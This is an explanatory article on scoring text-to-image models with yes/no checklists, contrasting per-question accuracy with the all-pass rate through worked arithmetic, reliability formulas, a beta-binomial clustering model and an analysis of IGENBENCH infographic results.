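# Per-question accuracy and whole-image reliability in image generation

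## How a generated image is checked against its requirements

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the text. Autoregressive models build the image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Both methods involve chance, so the same prompt normally yields a different image on each run. People create more than 3 billion new images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

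Many of those images have few requirements, meaning things that the finished image must show or respect. A sunset over a lake has two or three. Charts, diagrams and posters have many more. *IGENBENCH* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests image models on infographics, which combine charts with text and illustration. One of its prompts describes a chart of the world's most visited websites, with a title and a subtitle on the left and fifteen circles sized according to each site's traffic. Every circle needs a domain name, a number of visits, a rank and a small icon, which makes sixty requirements without counting the circles' sizes. The prompt also includes a legend with four countries, a large letter G near the title and a hand-shaped cursor near the top.

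Images of business documents generally have to meet many requirements. For *BizGenEval*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected real slides, charts, webpages, posters and scientific figures and wrote prompts that a designer might plausibly receive for them. Prompts that must specify wording, layout or the look of individual elements are typically 200 to 1,400 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Most of that text describes fonts, positions, counts and arrows, and nearly every phrase adds a requirement that the image can fail to meet.

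Some requirements never appear in the prompt. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a prompt states from what it implies. For example, if a glass of water falls off a table, the picture should show water on the floor. One *BizGenEval* prompt is for a slide on the "elephant toothpaste" experiment, with a balanced chemical equation and a table of catalysts with plausible reaction rates. The prompt does not specify that manganese dioxide works faster than yeast, but a slide that reversed the two rates would still be wrong.

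An image model that draws a chart directly produces the title, bars and labels as pixels in one picture, without computing each bar's height from a number as a spreadsheet program does. Any of these elements can be wrong even if everything around it is right.

### From prompt to checklist

Researchers usually test such an image with checklist evaluation. They turn the requirements into checks, also known as verification questions. Each check is a yes/no question about whether one image meets one requirement. The procedure in *IGENBENCH* is a good example because Tang and colleagues publish the instructions for every stage.

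Before any image is generated, a language model rewrites each sentence of the prompt as a question that someone could answer from the image alone. For example, a prompt might describe a vertical bar chart and then add, "In this chart, each bar contains its numerical value inside it." The resulting question names the vertical bar chart, because a judge who sees the question by itself would not know which chart "this chart" refers to.

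An infographic can match every sentence of its description and still misreport its data, so the researchers add further checks on the data. Every chart gets a check for completeness (all the items are there, with no extras) and a check for encoding (sizes and lengths are roughly proportional to the numbers). If the prompt specifies a ranking, they also check the order, and if it specifies numeric labels, they check that the labels do not contradict one another. Most infographics have between 7 and 11 checks, and the whole benchmark has 5,259 checks for 600 prompts. The checks vary a good deal in importance. One is whether a cartoon robot holding money sits on the lower data line, and another is whether a chart of car brands has rectangles for exactly nine brands, which the check lists.

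The image model then produces an image from the prompt, and a judge checks it against the requirements. The judge may be a person or a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images as well as text). Tang and colleagues used Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro for their main results and had three computer science students answer the same kind of question for comparison. Both kinds of judge must answer "yes" only if the image clearly satisfies the requirement; partial success, ambiguity and missing evidence all count as "no". A subtitle with one garbled word fails, and so does a label too blurred to read. Judges sometimes wrongly answer "yes" or "no", and these errors affect any figure calculated from their answers.

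What remains is a row of ones and zeros for each image, and someone has to add them up.

Checking a generated image by answering questions about it dates from 2023. Until then, researchers mostly relied on a single score for the similarity between text and image, which didn't show what was wrong with the image. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write questions from the prompt and a second model to answer them from the image. For "a wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", the questions include whether there is a dog, whether it is wet and whether it is standing. TIFA's 4,081 prompts average about ten words and six questions each.

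Later that year, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that question lists of this kind were unreliable. Some questions combined several facts, so "Is there a blue motorcycle?" would get a "no" for both a red motorcycle and an empty street. Other questions repeated one another or asked about things that were not in the prompt. Models would also answer that a picture contained no motorcycle, then answer that the motorcycle was blue. Cho and colleagues therefore wanted each question to cover a single fact, and the list to cover the whole prompt and nothing else, without repeats. They also linked the questions, so that a "no" on the motorcycle cancels the question about its colour.

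Checklists have since grown much longer. *BizGenEval* has twenty checks for every prompt, ten easy and ten hard. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 310 difficult prompts from the logs of a public site where users compare image models. These prompts average about 430 words and 30 checks. Checklists have grown partly because the older tests no longer distinguish between the best models. Ban, Xie and colleagues report that the leading systems pass about 94% of the checks on the 2023 prompts of Cho and colleagues.

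### Two ways to add up the answers

Suppose there are n images. Image number i has kᵢ checks and passes cᵢ of them. Per-question accuracy is the fraction of all checks passed, pooled over all images:

per-question accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

The all-pass rate is the fraction of images that pass every one of their checks:

all-pass rate = (number of images with cᵢ = kᵢ) / n

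Tang and colleagues report these figures as Q-ACC and I-ACC. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction under other names, with people as judges. Annotators receive an image and a list of the "atoms" in its prompt, meaning its objects, attributes, counts and relations, and tick the ones that the image shows correctly. The prompt "Seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten atoms, and it counts as correct only if annotators tick all ten.

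An invented case shows how the two figures come apart. A publisher orders five bar charts, and each has ten checks.

| Image | Checks passed | Requirements not met | Passes every check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | none | yes |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | one bar is too tall | no |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | none | yes |
| 4 | 8 of 10 | the legend is missing; the bars are in the wrong order | no |
| 5 | 9 of 10 | the subtitle has a spelling mistake | no |

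The images pass 10 + 9 + 10 + 8 + 9 = 46 of 50 checks, so per-question accuracy is 92%. Only images 1 and 3 pass every check, so the all-pass rate is 2/5, or 40%. The other three are failing images, meaning that each fails at least one check. If all four failed checks had been on image 4, per-question accuracy would still be 92%, but the all-pass rate would be 80%.

Per-question accuracy also depends on how finely the researchers divide the requirements. *IGENBENCH* checks completeness with a single question about the whole chart, and its instructions forbid a separate question for each row of data. If one of the fifteen website circles is missing, the image scores 0 out of 1 on completeness. With one question per circle, the same image would score 14 out of 15. The all-pass rate would be the same with either list, provided that the judge answers correctly and both lists cover the same requirements,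 because an image with a missing circle would fail at least one question on each.

A repeated question gives one requirement double weight in the average but cannot change whether the whole image passes. Links between questions also affect the average. Ban and colleagues mark a check as failed if the check it depends on has failed. Under that rule, a missing legend fails its own check and every check on the legend's contents, whereas a spelling mistake in the subtitle may fail only one check, though either fault alone is enough to fail the whole image.

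The all-pass rate covers only what is on the checklist. A chart can pass all nine of its checks and still contain an error that none of them covers. Tang and colleagues leave out several things a reader might care about, such as whether colour-blind people can use the chart. A short or careless checklist will make the all-pass rate look better than it should.

Published scores differ in how they combine checks. Tang and colleagues pool the checks from all images, while Hu and colleagues score each image and then average the scores. The two methods give the same result when every image has the same number of checks, as in the table above, but otherwise they can differ noticeably. Suppose a simple chart passes all 5 of its checks and a crowded poster passes 12 of 20. Pooling the checks gives 17 out of 25, or 68%, while averaging the two image scores, 100% and 60%, gives 80%.

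Pooling weights each image by its number of checks, so the poster counts four times as much as the chart. Images with more checks are probably also harder to get right, in which case the pooled figure will be lower than the averaged one. In *IGENBENCH* the effect should be modest for most of the set, since an infographic with 11 checks has only about one and a half times the weight of one with 7. But a pooled 90% and an averaged 90% are slightly different results, so comparing scores from two benchmarks requires knowing how each was calculated. The all-pass rate avoids this problem because it counts each image once.

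Per-question accuracy is useful to a developer because it changes when a model gets better at legends or worse at bar heights, even if almost no image is entirely correct yet. Breaking it down by type of question indicates where to work next. But the publisher with five bar charts needs each whole chart to be right, because readers will take a false bar for data if nobody spots it. High per-question accuracy doesn't guarantee that. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the best model passed 90% of its checks, but only 49% of its infographics passed every check.

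## The arithmetic that links the two figures

Multiplying the ones and zeros in an image's row gives 1 if the image passed every check and 0 otherwise. The all-pass rate is the average of these products over all images. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product to score language models that must satisfy several instructions in one answer.

The average of the products depends both on per-question accuracy and on whether the failed checks are spread across many images or concentrated in a few. The examples below use invented numbers to show each effect separately.

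### The independence prediction

The simplest case is an image model that meets every requirement with the same probability p, where the result of one check has no bearing on the others. Say that p is 90% and the model draws 1,000 charts with ten checks each. About 900 charts pass the first check. Of those, 90% also pass the second, which leaves 810, and 90% of those pass the third, which leaves 729. After the tenth check about 349 charts remain. Each check multiplies the number of survivors by p, so for k checks:

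independence prediction = p × p × … × p = pᵏ

| Per-question accuracy | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Even when a model is right on 99% of checks, the formula predicts at least one error in almost 40% of images with fifty checks each.

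The result depends mainly on how many checks an image fails on average. If each check fails with probability ε = 1 − p, that average is εk. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), which applies the formula to chains of reasoning steps, proves that (1 − ε)^k is never more than e^(−εk), because each factor 1 − ε is no larger than e^(−ε). So if images fail one check on average, at most 37% of them pass every check. Ten checks at 90% give 35%, and a hundred checks at 99% give 37%. Doubling the number of requirements lowers the pass rate about as much as doubling the failure rate per check.

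A publisher is more likely to start from the other end, with an all-pass rate in mind, and ask how accurate the model must be on each check. The answer is the k-th root of the target:

p = (target all-pass rate)^(1/k)

For ten checks and a target of 95%, this is 0.95^(1/10) = 0.9949, or about 99.5% per check.

| Target all-pass rate | 10 checks | 20 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.30% | 96.59% | 98.62% |
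| 95% | 99.49% | 99.74% | 99.90% |
| 99% | 99.90% | 99.95% | 99.98% |

A developer whose model now passes 90% of its checks would have to cut failures from 100 per thousand checks to about 5. Over ten checks, improving from 90% to 91% raises the predicted all-pass rate by 4 percentage points, while improving from 98% to 99% raises it by 9. When per-question accuracy is already high, a small further gain can therefore make a large difference to the number of usable images.

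Checklists differ in length, so the prediction for a whole benchmark should be calculated for each image and then averaged. Using the mean number of checks instead gives too low a figure, because removing checks from a list raises the predicted pass rate more than adding the same number lowers it. At 90% per check, if half the images have 5 checks and half have 15, the correct prediction is 40%, compared with 35% if every image has 10. The difference is small when the lists are of similar length. If half the images have 7 checks and half have 11, roughly the range in Tang and colleagues' benchmark, it is less than one percentage point.

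Engineers know the formula as the reliability of a series system, which works only if all its parts work. According to the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998), the formula goes back to the team that built the V-1 missile during the Second World War. Eric Pieruschka's theory was that if one element survives with probability 1/x, n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ. For parts that differ, engineers multiply the separate reliabilities, a rule that some call Lusser's law after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser.

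NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, part of the US standards agency's online engineering handbook, states that the series model assumes the parts fail independently and the first failure brings down the whole system. The second assumption is true of the all-pass rate by definition. Engineers can avoid the second assumption by adding a spare part in parallel, so that the system survives one failure. This does not work for a picture, since a second, correct title does not cancel a misspelt one.

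Independence is much less certain. An image model draws the title, the bars and the labels together, so one misreading of the prompt can spoil all of them, whereas separately manufactured parts may well fail for unrelated reasons. Xu and colleagues found that language models' pass rates fell roughly multiplicatively with each added constraint, and *SWE-IF* (2025) reports the same pattern for coding tasks. A multiplicative decline can still be slower or faster than pᵏ.

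### How far the all-pass rate can stray

If checks don't pass or fail independently, the same per-question accuracy can go with very different all-pass rates. With 100 images, ten checks per image and 90% accuracy, 100 of the 1,000 checks fail. If the model garbles the small source line under every chart and gets everything else right, each image fails one check and the all-pass rate is zero. If it instead gets ten prompts so wrong that those images fail all ten checks, the other 90 images pass every check and the all-pass rate is 90%.

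No arrangement can do worse than the first or better than the second. A failing image has at least one failed check, so the failing images cannot outnumber the failed checks. With n images there are nk(1 − p) failed checks, which means that at least a fraction 1 − k(1 − p) of the images must pass. (If this is negative, the limit is zero.) In the other direction, one image can take up at most k failed checks, so at least n(1 − p) images must fail. Together:

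max(0, 1 − k(1 − p)) ≤ all-pass rate ≤ p

For ten checks per image, the limits are as follows.

| Per-question accuracy | Lowest possible all-pass rate | Independence prediction | Highest possible all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 10.7% | 80% |
| 90% | 0% | 34.9% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 95.1% | 99.5% |

For images with ten checks each, a per-question accuracy of 90% allows an all-pass rate anywhere from 0% to 90%. At 99.5%, the all-pass rate must lie between 95% and 99.5%, and independent failures would put it at about 95.1%, close to the minimum. Failures this rare seldom fall on the same image by chance, so independent failures are spread across nearly as many images as possible. Someone who needs 95% of ten-check images to be right can therefore rely on a per-question accuracy of 99.5%, however the failures cluster.

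The upper limit does not always hold when checklists differ in length. If a simple chart passes all 5 of its checks and a crowded poster fails all 20, the pooled accuracy is 5/25, or 20%, but half the images pass. An all-pass rate above the per-question accuracy is therefore unusual, but not a mistake. The lower limit still holds, with k as the mean number of checks per image.

### Unequal difficulty

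Checks on the same image are rarely equally hard. A model may reliably draw a vertical bar chart but often fail to make fifteen circles proportional to fifteen numbers. If nine checks always pass and the tenth passes half the time, the average pass rate is 95%, and assuming independence predicts that 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of images pass all ten. The true rate is 50%, because only the tenth check ever fails.

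The checks in this example can be perfectly independent. The prediction goes wrong because it replaces ten different probabilities with their average. For two checks with probabilities p + d and p − d, the product is

(p + d)(p − d) = p² − d²

which is always less than p² unless d is zero. The same holds for longer lists: for a given average, the product is largest when all the probabilities are equal. Moderate differences cost little. Five checks at 99% and five at 81% average 90%, and their product is 33% instead of 35%. A single very hard check costs far more. If nine checks always pass and one never does, the average is still 90% and no image is ever right.

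A researcher who knows the pass rate of each kind of check can avoid this error by multiplying those rates directly. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that follow several instructions at once. It uses two versions of each rate, one measured with that instruction alone and one measured with the others also in the prompt. The two will differ if a model gets worse at each task as more instructions are added. An image model may spell a title correctly on an empty poster and misspell it on a crowded one, so the p in pᵏ has to come from the crowded posters.

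Differences between images work in the opposite direction. Suppose half the prompts are so easy that the model passes every check, while on the other half it passes each check with probability 80%. The average is 90% again, and the prediction for ten checks is again 35%. But all of the easy images pass, along with 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the difficult ones:

all-pass rate = ½ × 1.00 + ½ × 0.11 = 0.55

Half the images in this set have a 100% chance of passing each check and half have an 80% chance, whereas every image in a uniform set has a 90% chance. Raising an image's chance per check from 90% to 100% increases its chance of passing every check by 65 percentage points, from 35% to 100%. Lowering it from 90% to 80% reduces that chance by only 24 points, from 35% to 11%, because it was already low. Among 100 such images, about 45 fail at least one check, all of them from the difficult 50. If all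 100 were equally difficult, about 65 would fail.

Both effects can occur in one benchmark and cancel out. A model tested on 100 charts, with ten checks each, might always draw 35 simple charts perfectly and always misplace the legend on the other 65, with 35 further failures spread among those 65. It would pass 90% of its checks and 35% of its images, which matches the independence prediction even though its failures are not independent. Agreement with pᵏ is therefore weak evidence that the checks pass and fail independently.

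### The beta-binomial model

The half-and-half example is crude, since real prompts do not divide into two kinds. Statisticians often model clustering with the beta-binomial distribution, which gives each image its own pass probability. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with mean p. Once an image has its probability, its checks pass or fail independently. One extra parameter, the correlation ρ (rho) between two checks on the same image, controls how much the pass probability varies from image to image.

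Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, use this model for repeated judgements that a language model makes about the same item. Harada and colleagues use a beta-binomial model as another way of estimating how often a language model follows all its instructions. In Zhang and Martinez's notation, the beta distribution has the parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where

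s = (1 − ρ)/ρ

At ρ = 0 all the images are equally difficult, and the model reduces to independent checks. At ρ = 1 each image passes all its checks or fails all of them. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, any one check fails 10% of the time. If another check on the same image has already failed, that figure rises to 19%, because the image is probably one of the difficult ones.

Passing a check is evidence in the other direction. After an image has passed j checks, the probability that it passes the next one is (ps + j)/(s + j). Here s is 9 and ps is 8.1, so the first check passes with probability 8.1/9, or 90%. The second passes with probability 9.1/10, or 91%, if the first has passed. The third is at 10.1/11, or 91.8%, and by the tenth the figure is 17.1/18, or 95%. The all-pass rate is the product of these rising probabilities:

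all-pass rate = (ps/s) × ((ps + 1)/(s + 1)) × … × ((ps + k − 1)/(s + k − 1))

With p at 90%, the probability of passing all ten checks is 0.48, compared with 0.35 under independence. The table gives the results for other correlations at the same p.

| Correlation ρ | All-pass rate, 10 checks | All-pass rate, 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
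| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in any one pair of checks, but it makes a considerable difference on long lists. With twenty checks, it nearly triples the share of images that pass.

One way to estimate ρ from a benchmark is to find the value that reproduces the observed all-pass rate. The other is to use the spread in the number of checks that images pass. Correlation multiplies the variance of that number by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. For ten checks and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the ten checks on an image carry only as much information about per-question accuracy as 10/1.9, or about 5.3, independent ones. With 100 images and 1,000 checks, a per-question accuracy of 90% then has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the checks were treated as independent.

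A single parameter cannot capture every pattern of failure. In the half-and-half example, the correlation between two checks on the same image is 0.11. A beta-binomial model with the same average and correlation gives an all-pass rate of 0.50, but the correct figure is 0.55. The two figures differ because the all-pass rate is sensitive to the share of images that the image model is certain to get right, and the beta-binomial model does not match that share. A similar limitation has come up with language models that attempt the same problems many times. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier researchers considered the standard beta distribution too inflexible to describe how success rates vary from problem to problem, and used a version with a third parameter.

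The beta-binomial model also treats all checks on an image as equally hard. If one difficult check pushes the all-pass rate below pᵏ, no value of ρ will fit, because positive correlation can only raise the rate. A positive ρ also doesn't show why failures cluster. Some prompts may be harder than others, or one fault may fail several checks at once, as when a missing legend also fails the questions about its contents. To tell these apart, a researcher can generate many images from each prompt. The same prompts will keep failing if they differ in difficulty, while shared faults will produce badly damaged images across all the prompts.

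### Failed checks per failing image

Another way to describe clustering needs no statistical model, only counting. Let Q be the pooled per-question accuracy, A the all-pass rate and k the mean number of checks per image. For n images, the total number of checks is nk, and nk(1 − Q) of them fail. The number of failing images is n(1 − A). Every failed check belongs to a failing image, so dividing one number by the other gives the average number of failed checks on a failing image:

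failed checks per failing image = nk(1 − Q) / n(1 − A) = k(1 − Q)/(1 − A)

The publisher's five bar charts had ten checks each, a per-question accuracy of 92% and an all-pass rate of 40%. The formula gives 10 × 0.08 / 0.60, or about 1.33 failed checks per failing chart, which matches the four failed checks on three failing charts. It holds for any pattern of failures, as long as at least one image fails, so a reader can calculate this average from three published numbers without the individual answers.

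The identity requires pooled accuracy. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, instead pairs an all-or-nothing rate with an average of each task's own score. If C is an average of that kind, (1 − C)/(1 − A) gives the mean share of checks failed by the cases that fail at least one. The chart that passed 5 of 5 checks and the poster that passed 12 of 20 had a pooled accuracy of 68% and an averaged accuracy of 80%. Their all-pass rate is 50%, and their mean number of checks is 12.5. The identity correctly gives 12.5 × 0.32 / 0.50 = 8 failed checks on the poster, and the second formula correctly gives 0.20/0.50, or 40% of its checks. Using the averaged 80% in the identity would wrongly give 5 failed checks.

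The next table applies the identity to the earlier examples. Each has ten checks per image and a per-question accuracy of 90%.

| Where the failed checks fall | All-pass rate | Failed checks per failing image |
|---|---|---|
| One on every image | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independently, all images equally difficult | 35% | 1.5 |
| Beta-binomial, correlation 0.1 | 48% | 1.9 |
| Half the images at 100% per check, half at 80% | 55% | 2.2 |
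| All on one image in ten | 90% | 10.0 |

For a fixed accuracy and number of checks, a higher all-pass rate always means more failed checks per failing image, because the same failures are spread over fewer images. A low number of failed checks per failing image means that the typical failing image is nearly right, which is unsurprising for an accurate model. With ten checks per image and 99% accuracy per check, a failing image would have 1.05 failed checks on average if checks failed independently, because two failures would rarely occur on the same image. At 90% accuracy, the average would be 1.5. The useful comparison is therefore between the measured number and the value under independence at the same accuracy.

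The same average can also come from very different sets of images. If ten failing images have 19 failed checks in total, the average is 1.9. Each image might have one or two failed checks, or nine might have one each while the tenth fails all ten of its checks. There may also be fewer faults to correct than failed checks, since redrawing one legend may fix several of them.

### Two models in opposite order

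Per-question accuracy doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in a few images or spread across many, so it can rank two models differently from whole-image reliability. For example, suppose two models each draw the same 100 charts, with ten checks per chart. Model X draws 60 charts perfectly and fails five checks on each of the other 40. Model Y draws 20 charts perfectly and fails one check on each of the other 80. Model Y has the higher per-question accuracy, 92% to 80%, but Model X has the higher whole-image reliability, 60% to 20%.

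| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failed checks, out of 1,000 | 200 | 80 |
| Per-question accuracy | 80% | 92% |
| All-pass rate | 60% | 20% |
| Failed checks per failing image | 5 | 1 |

Y is well ahead on per-question accuracy, but X leads by an even wider margin on the all-pass rate. Which model is better depends on what happens to the failing images. A publisher who can recognise and discard these gets three times as many finished charts from X. If a designer will correct every chart by hand, Y may be better, because it leaves 80 failed checks to fix instead of 200.

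Less extreme patterns can also produce a reversal. Under the beta-binomial model with ten checks, an accuracy of 90% and a correlation of 0.2 give an all-pass rate of 57%. A second model with an accuracy of 92% and no correlation has an all-pass rate of 43%, which is 14 points lower even though its accuracy is two points higher. This could not happen if both models had independent, equally difficult checks, because pᵏ always rises with p.

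Given the limits on the all-pass rate, a large enough lead in per-question accuracy guarantees that Y's all-pass rate is at least as high as X's. With k checks on every image, Y's all-pass rate is at least 1 − k(1 − Q), where Q is Y's per-question accuracy, and X's all-pass rate is at most X's per-question accuracy. Y therefore does at least as well as X on both measures if its failure rate per check is no more than 1/k of X's. With ten checks per image and X at 80% per-question accuracy, Y would need at least 98% for this guarantee.

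## Infographics: most checks pass, half the images fail

The results of *IGENBENCH* contain a reversal of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 passes fewer checks than ByteDance's Seedream-4.5 but draws twice as many infographics that pass every check. Tang and colleagues released the benchmark in January 2026 and published it in July at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology. *IGENBENCH* reports both the per-question accuracy and the all-pass rate of ten image models, so its results can be used to test the independence prediction on real images.

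### Prompts, checks and scores

The 600 prompts describe real infographics. Tang and colleagues sorted published examples into 30 chart types, including pie charts, line graphs and alluvial diagrams, in which bands of different widths show flows between groups. One type is for infographics that combine several charts. Within each type, they grouped similar examples and picked from different groups to avoid testing the same design repeatedly. They also threw out blurred images, empty templates, screenshots of software and charts with no other design elements.

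A vision-language model then described each infographic in one paragraph of at most ten sentences, followed by the data. Its instructions were to copy all the visible text word for word and to ignore colours, fonts and other styling. A generated image can therefore use any style without failing a check.

Each prompt has 8.77 checks on average, and each check belongs to one of ten types. Three of the researchers agreed on the types after examining 300 infographics. Four types concern the data: completeness, encoding, ordering and data marks (whether the bars, points or regions representing the data are drawn as described). The other six cover the title, kind of chart, axes, legend, annotations and decoration.

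Every model draws one image per prompt.

| Image model | Per-question accuracy | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nanobanana-Pro (Google) | 90% | 49% |
| Seedream-4.5 (ByteDance) | 61% | 6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 55% | 12% |
| Nanobanana (Google) | 48% | 2% |
| Qwen-Image | 36% | 1% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 35% | 0% |
| P-Image | 34% | 0% |
| Image-01 | 13% | 0% |
| HiDream-I1 | 11% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 10% | 0% |

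Nanobanana-Pro drew about 294 fully correct infographics out of 600. The other nine models together drew about 126 out of 5,400. The bottom six models have nearly the same all-pass rate, although Qwen-Image passes more than three times as many checks as FLUX.1-dev.

The prompt about the world's most visited websites shows how a good image can fail. It specifies fifteen circles, but Nanobanana-Pro drew sixteen and gave some of them the wrong colour. A reader would have to count the circles to notice the extra one. An image with an extra circle fails the completeness check but can still pass the checks on the title, legend and icons. Seedream-4.5 and Qwen-Image made worse mistakes on the same prompt, including a wrong ranking order and garbled labels.

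General appearance is a poor guide to such errors. Tang and colleagues also used CLIP, a model that compares the overall content of pictures, to measure how closely each generated image resembled the original infographic. Nanobanana-Pro and Z-Image-Turbo both scored 0.80, but one got about half its infographics completely right and the other almost none.

### Which checks fail

The next table gives the share of checks passed for each type, starting with the type that the ten models find hardest on average.

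| Type of check | Nanobanana-Pro | Seedream-4.5 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data completeness | 84% | 34% | 38% | 21% |
| Data encoding | 86% | 37% | 48% | 26% |
| Data ordering | 90% | 47% | 44% | 27% |
| Data marks | 87% | 48% | 57% | 35% |
| Annotations | 93% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Axes and scales | 93% | 70% | 54% | 40% |
| Legend | 96% | 81% | 57% | 46% |
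| Chart type | 92% | 68% | 68% | 49% |
| Title and subtitle | 98% | 95% | 60% | 54% |
| Decoration | 94% | 84% | 80% | 66% |

The models score lower on all four kinds of data check than on any of the other six kinds. They do best on decoration, where a check might require only a cartoon robot in roughly the right place, and next best on titles, which the prompt quotes in full.

Completeness is hard partly because a single check covers every item in the chart. If a model drew each of fifteen circles correctly 99% of the time, independently, it would pass only 86% (0.99¹⁵) of such checks, which is close to Nanobanana-Pro's 84%. A score of 84% therefore doesn't mean that the model loses 16% of the data.

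Encoding is a different problem because the model has to turn numbers into sizes without calculating them. One check in the benchmark is whether the areas in a diagram are proportional to values that include 814, 800, 327 and 271. The first two areas should be almost equal, and the third should be slightly larger than the fourth. The judge tended to miss subtle violations of this kind, so the real pass rates for encoding may be somewhat lower than those in the table.

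For Nanobanana-Pro, the data checks account for most of the loss. If an infographic had one check of each type and the model passed them independently, multiplying its ten pass rates would give an all-pass rate of 40%. That rate would rise to 70% if the model never failed the four kinds of data check, but only to 57% if it never failed the other six kinds.

Every chart has a completeness check, so if each infographic contained one chart, Seedream-4.5's all-pass rate could not exceed 34%, however well it drew titles and legends. The actual limit is slightly different because some infographics contain several charts.

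The ten models pass an average of 53% of checks on pie charts but only 25% on bump charts, which use crossing lines to show how a ranking changes over time. Radar charts and alluvial diagrams are also among the hardest chart types. The models rank in much the same order across chart types, so Nanobanana-Pro's lead does not come from a few easy formats.

### One or two errors per image?

Tang and colleagues describe their results as a "long-tail" failure mode, in which image models get many aspects of an infographic right but often fail on "at least one or two critical dimensions". They conclude that businesses and schools cannot yet rely on these models to produce accurate infographics without supervision.

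Taken literally, "at least one or two" would also fit an image with eight errors. But the description suggests images that are nearly right, and the published scores make it possible to test this. The identity k(1 − Q)/(1 − A) gives the number of failed checks per failing image. For Nanobanana-Pro this is

8.77 × 0.10 / 0.51 = 1.7

This calculation and the other derived figures below are not in the paper. They are approximate because they are based on the paper's scores, which are rounded to two decimal places. For Nanobanana-Pro, rounding alone means the result could be anywhere between 1.6 and 1.8.

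| | Nanobanana-Pro | Seedream-4.5 | GPT-Image-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed checks per failing image | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| The same, if checks failed independently | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| All-pass rate | 49% | 6% | 12% |
| Independence prediction | 40% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Of the ten models, only Nanobanana-Pro fits the description. Its failing images average about 1.7 failed checks, and most of them must have one or two. Every failing image has at least one, so the average would be higher if more than about 36% had three or more.

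Failing images from Seedream-4.5 and GPT-Image-1.5 fail about four of their roughly nine checks. An average of 4.5 could still include many near misses, but only if most of the other failing images failed almost every check. The weaker models' failures can't be described as near misses. FLUX.1-dev fails about 7.9 of 8.8 checks on a typical image.

"Dimensions" may mean types of check, and several failed checks can belong to one type. An image with three garbled annotations, for example, might fail three checks but only one dimension. This could lower the figures for Seedream-4.5 and GPT-Image-1.5 somewhat, but they are unlikely to fall to one or two, since both models fail more than half of their completeness, encoding and ordering checks, and most infographics have at least two of these.

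The published scores also don't show whether the errors are "critical". A misplaced cartoon robot and a missing country each count as one failed check. Nanobanana-Pro scores lowest on completeness, encoding and data marks, which suggests that many of its errors affect the data. But in some of its failing images, the only error may be decorative.

### More perfect images than chance predicts

All three models produce more fully correct images than they would if every check passed independently at the same rate. In 600 attempts, Nanobanana-Pro produces about 294 fully correct images, compared with about 238 expected under independence. Seedream-4.5 produces about 36, compared with about 8 expected, and GPT-Image-1.5 produces about 72, compared with about 3 expected.

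Neither the varying length of the checklists nor unequal difficulty between types could explain GPT-Image-1.5's result, which is more than twenty times the prediction.

The excess of perfect images over the prediction shows this clustering much more clearly than the number of failed checks per failing image. GPT-Image-1.5 averages 4.5 failed checks per failing image, only slightly more than the 4.0 expected under independence. When a model fails almost every image, even a large proportional increase in perfect images hardly changes how many failing images share the errors. Here, 72 perfect images out of 600 instead of the predicted 3 leaves 528 failing images instead of 597.

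Because of this clustering, GPT-Image-1.5 has a higher all-pass rate than Seedream-4.5 (12% to 6%) despite its lower per-question accuracy (55% to 61%). The all-pass gap of about 36 images is more than three standard errors, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. The accuracy gap is also too large to attribute to chance.

The models' different strengths may be part of the explanation. Seedream-4.5 gets 95% of titles and 81% of legends right, compared with 60% and 57% for GPT-Image-1.5. But GPT-Image-1.5 does better on the completeness and encoding checks, which every chart has to pass. If these two checks were independent, 18% of GPT-Image-1.5's charts would pass both, compared with 13% of Seedream-4.5's.

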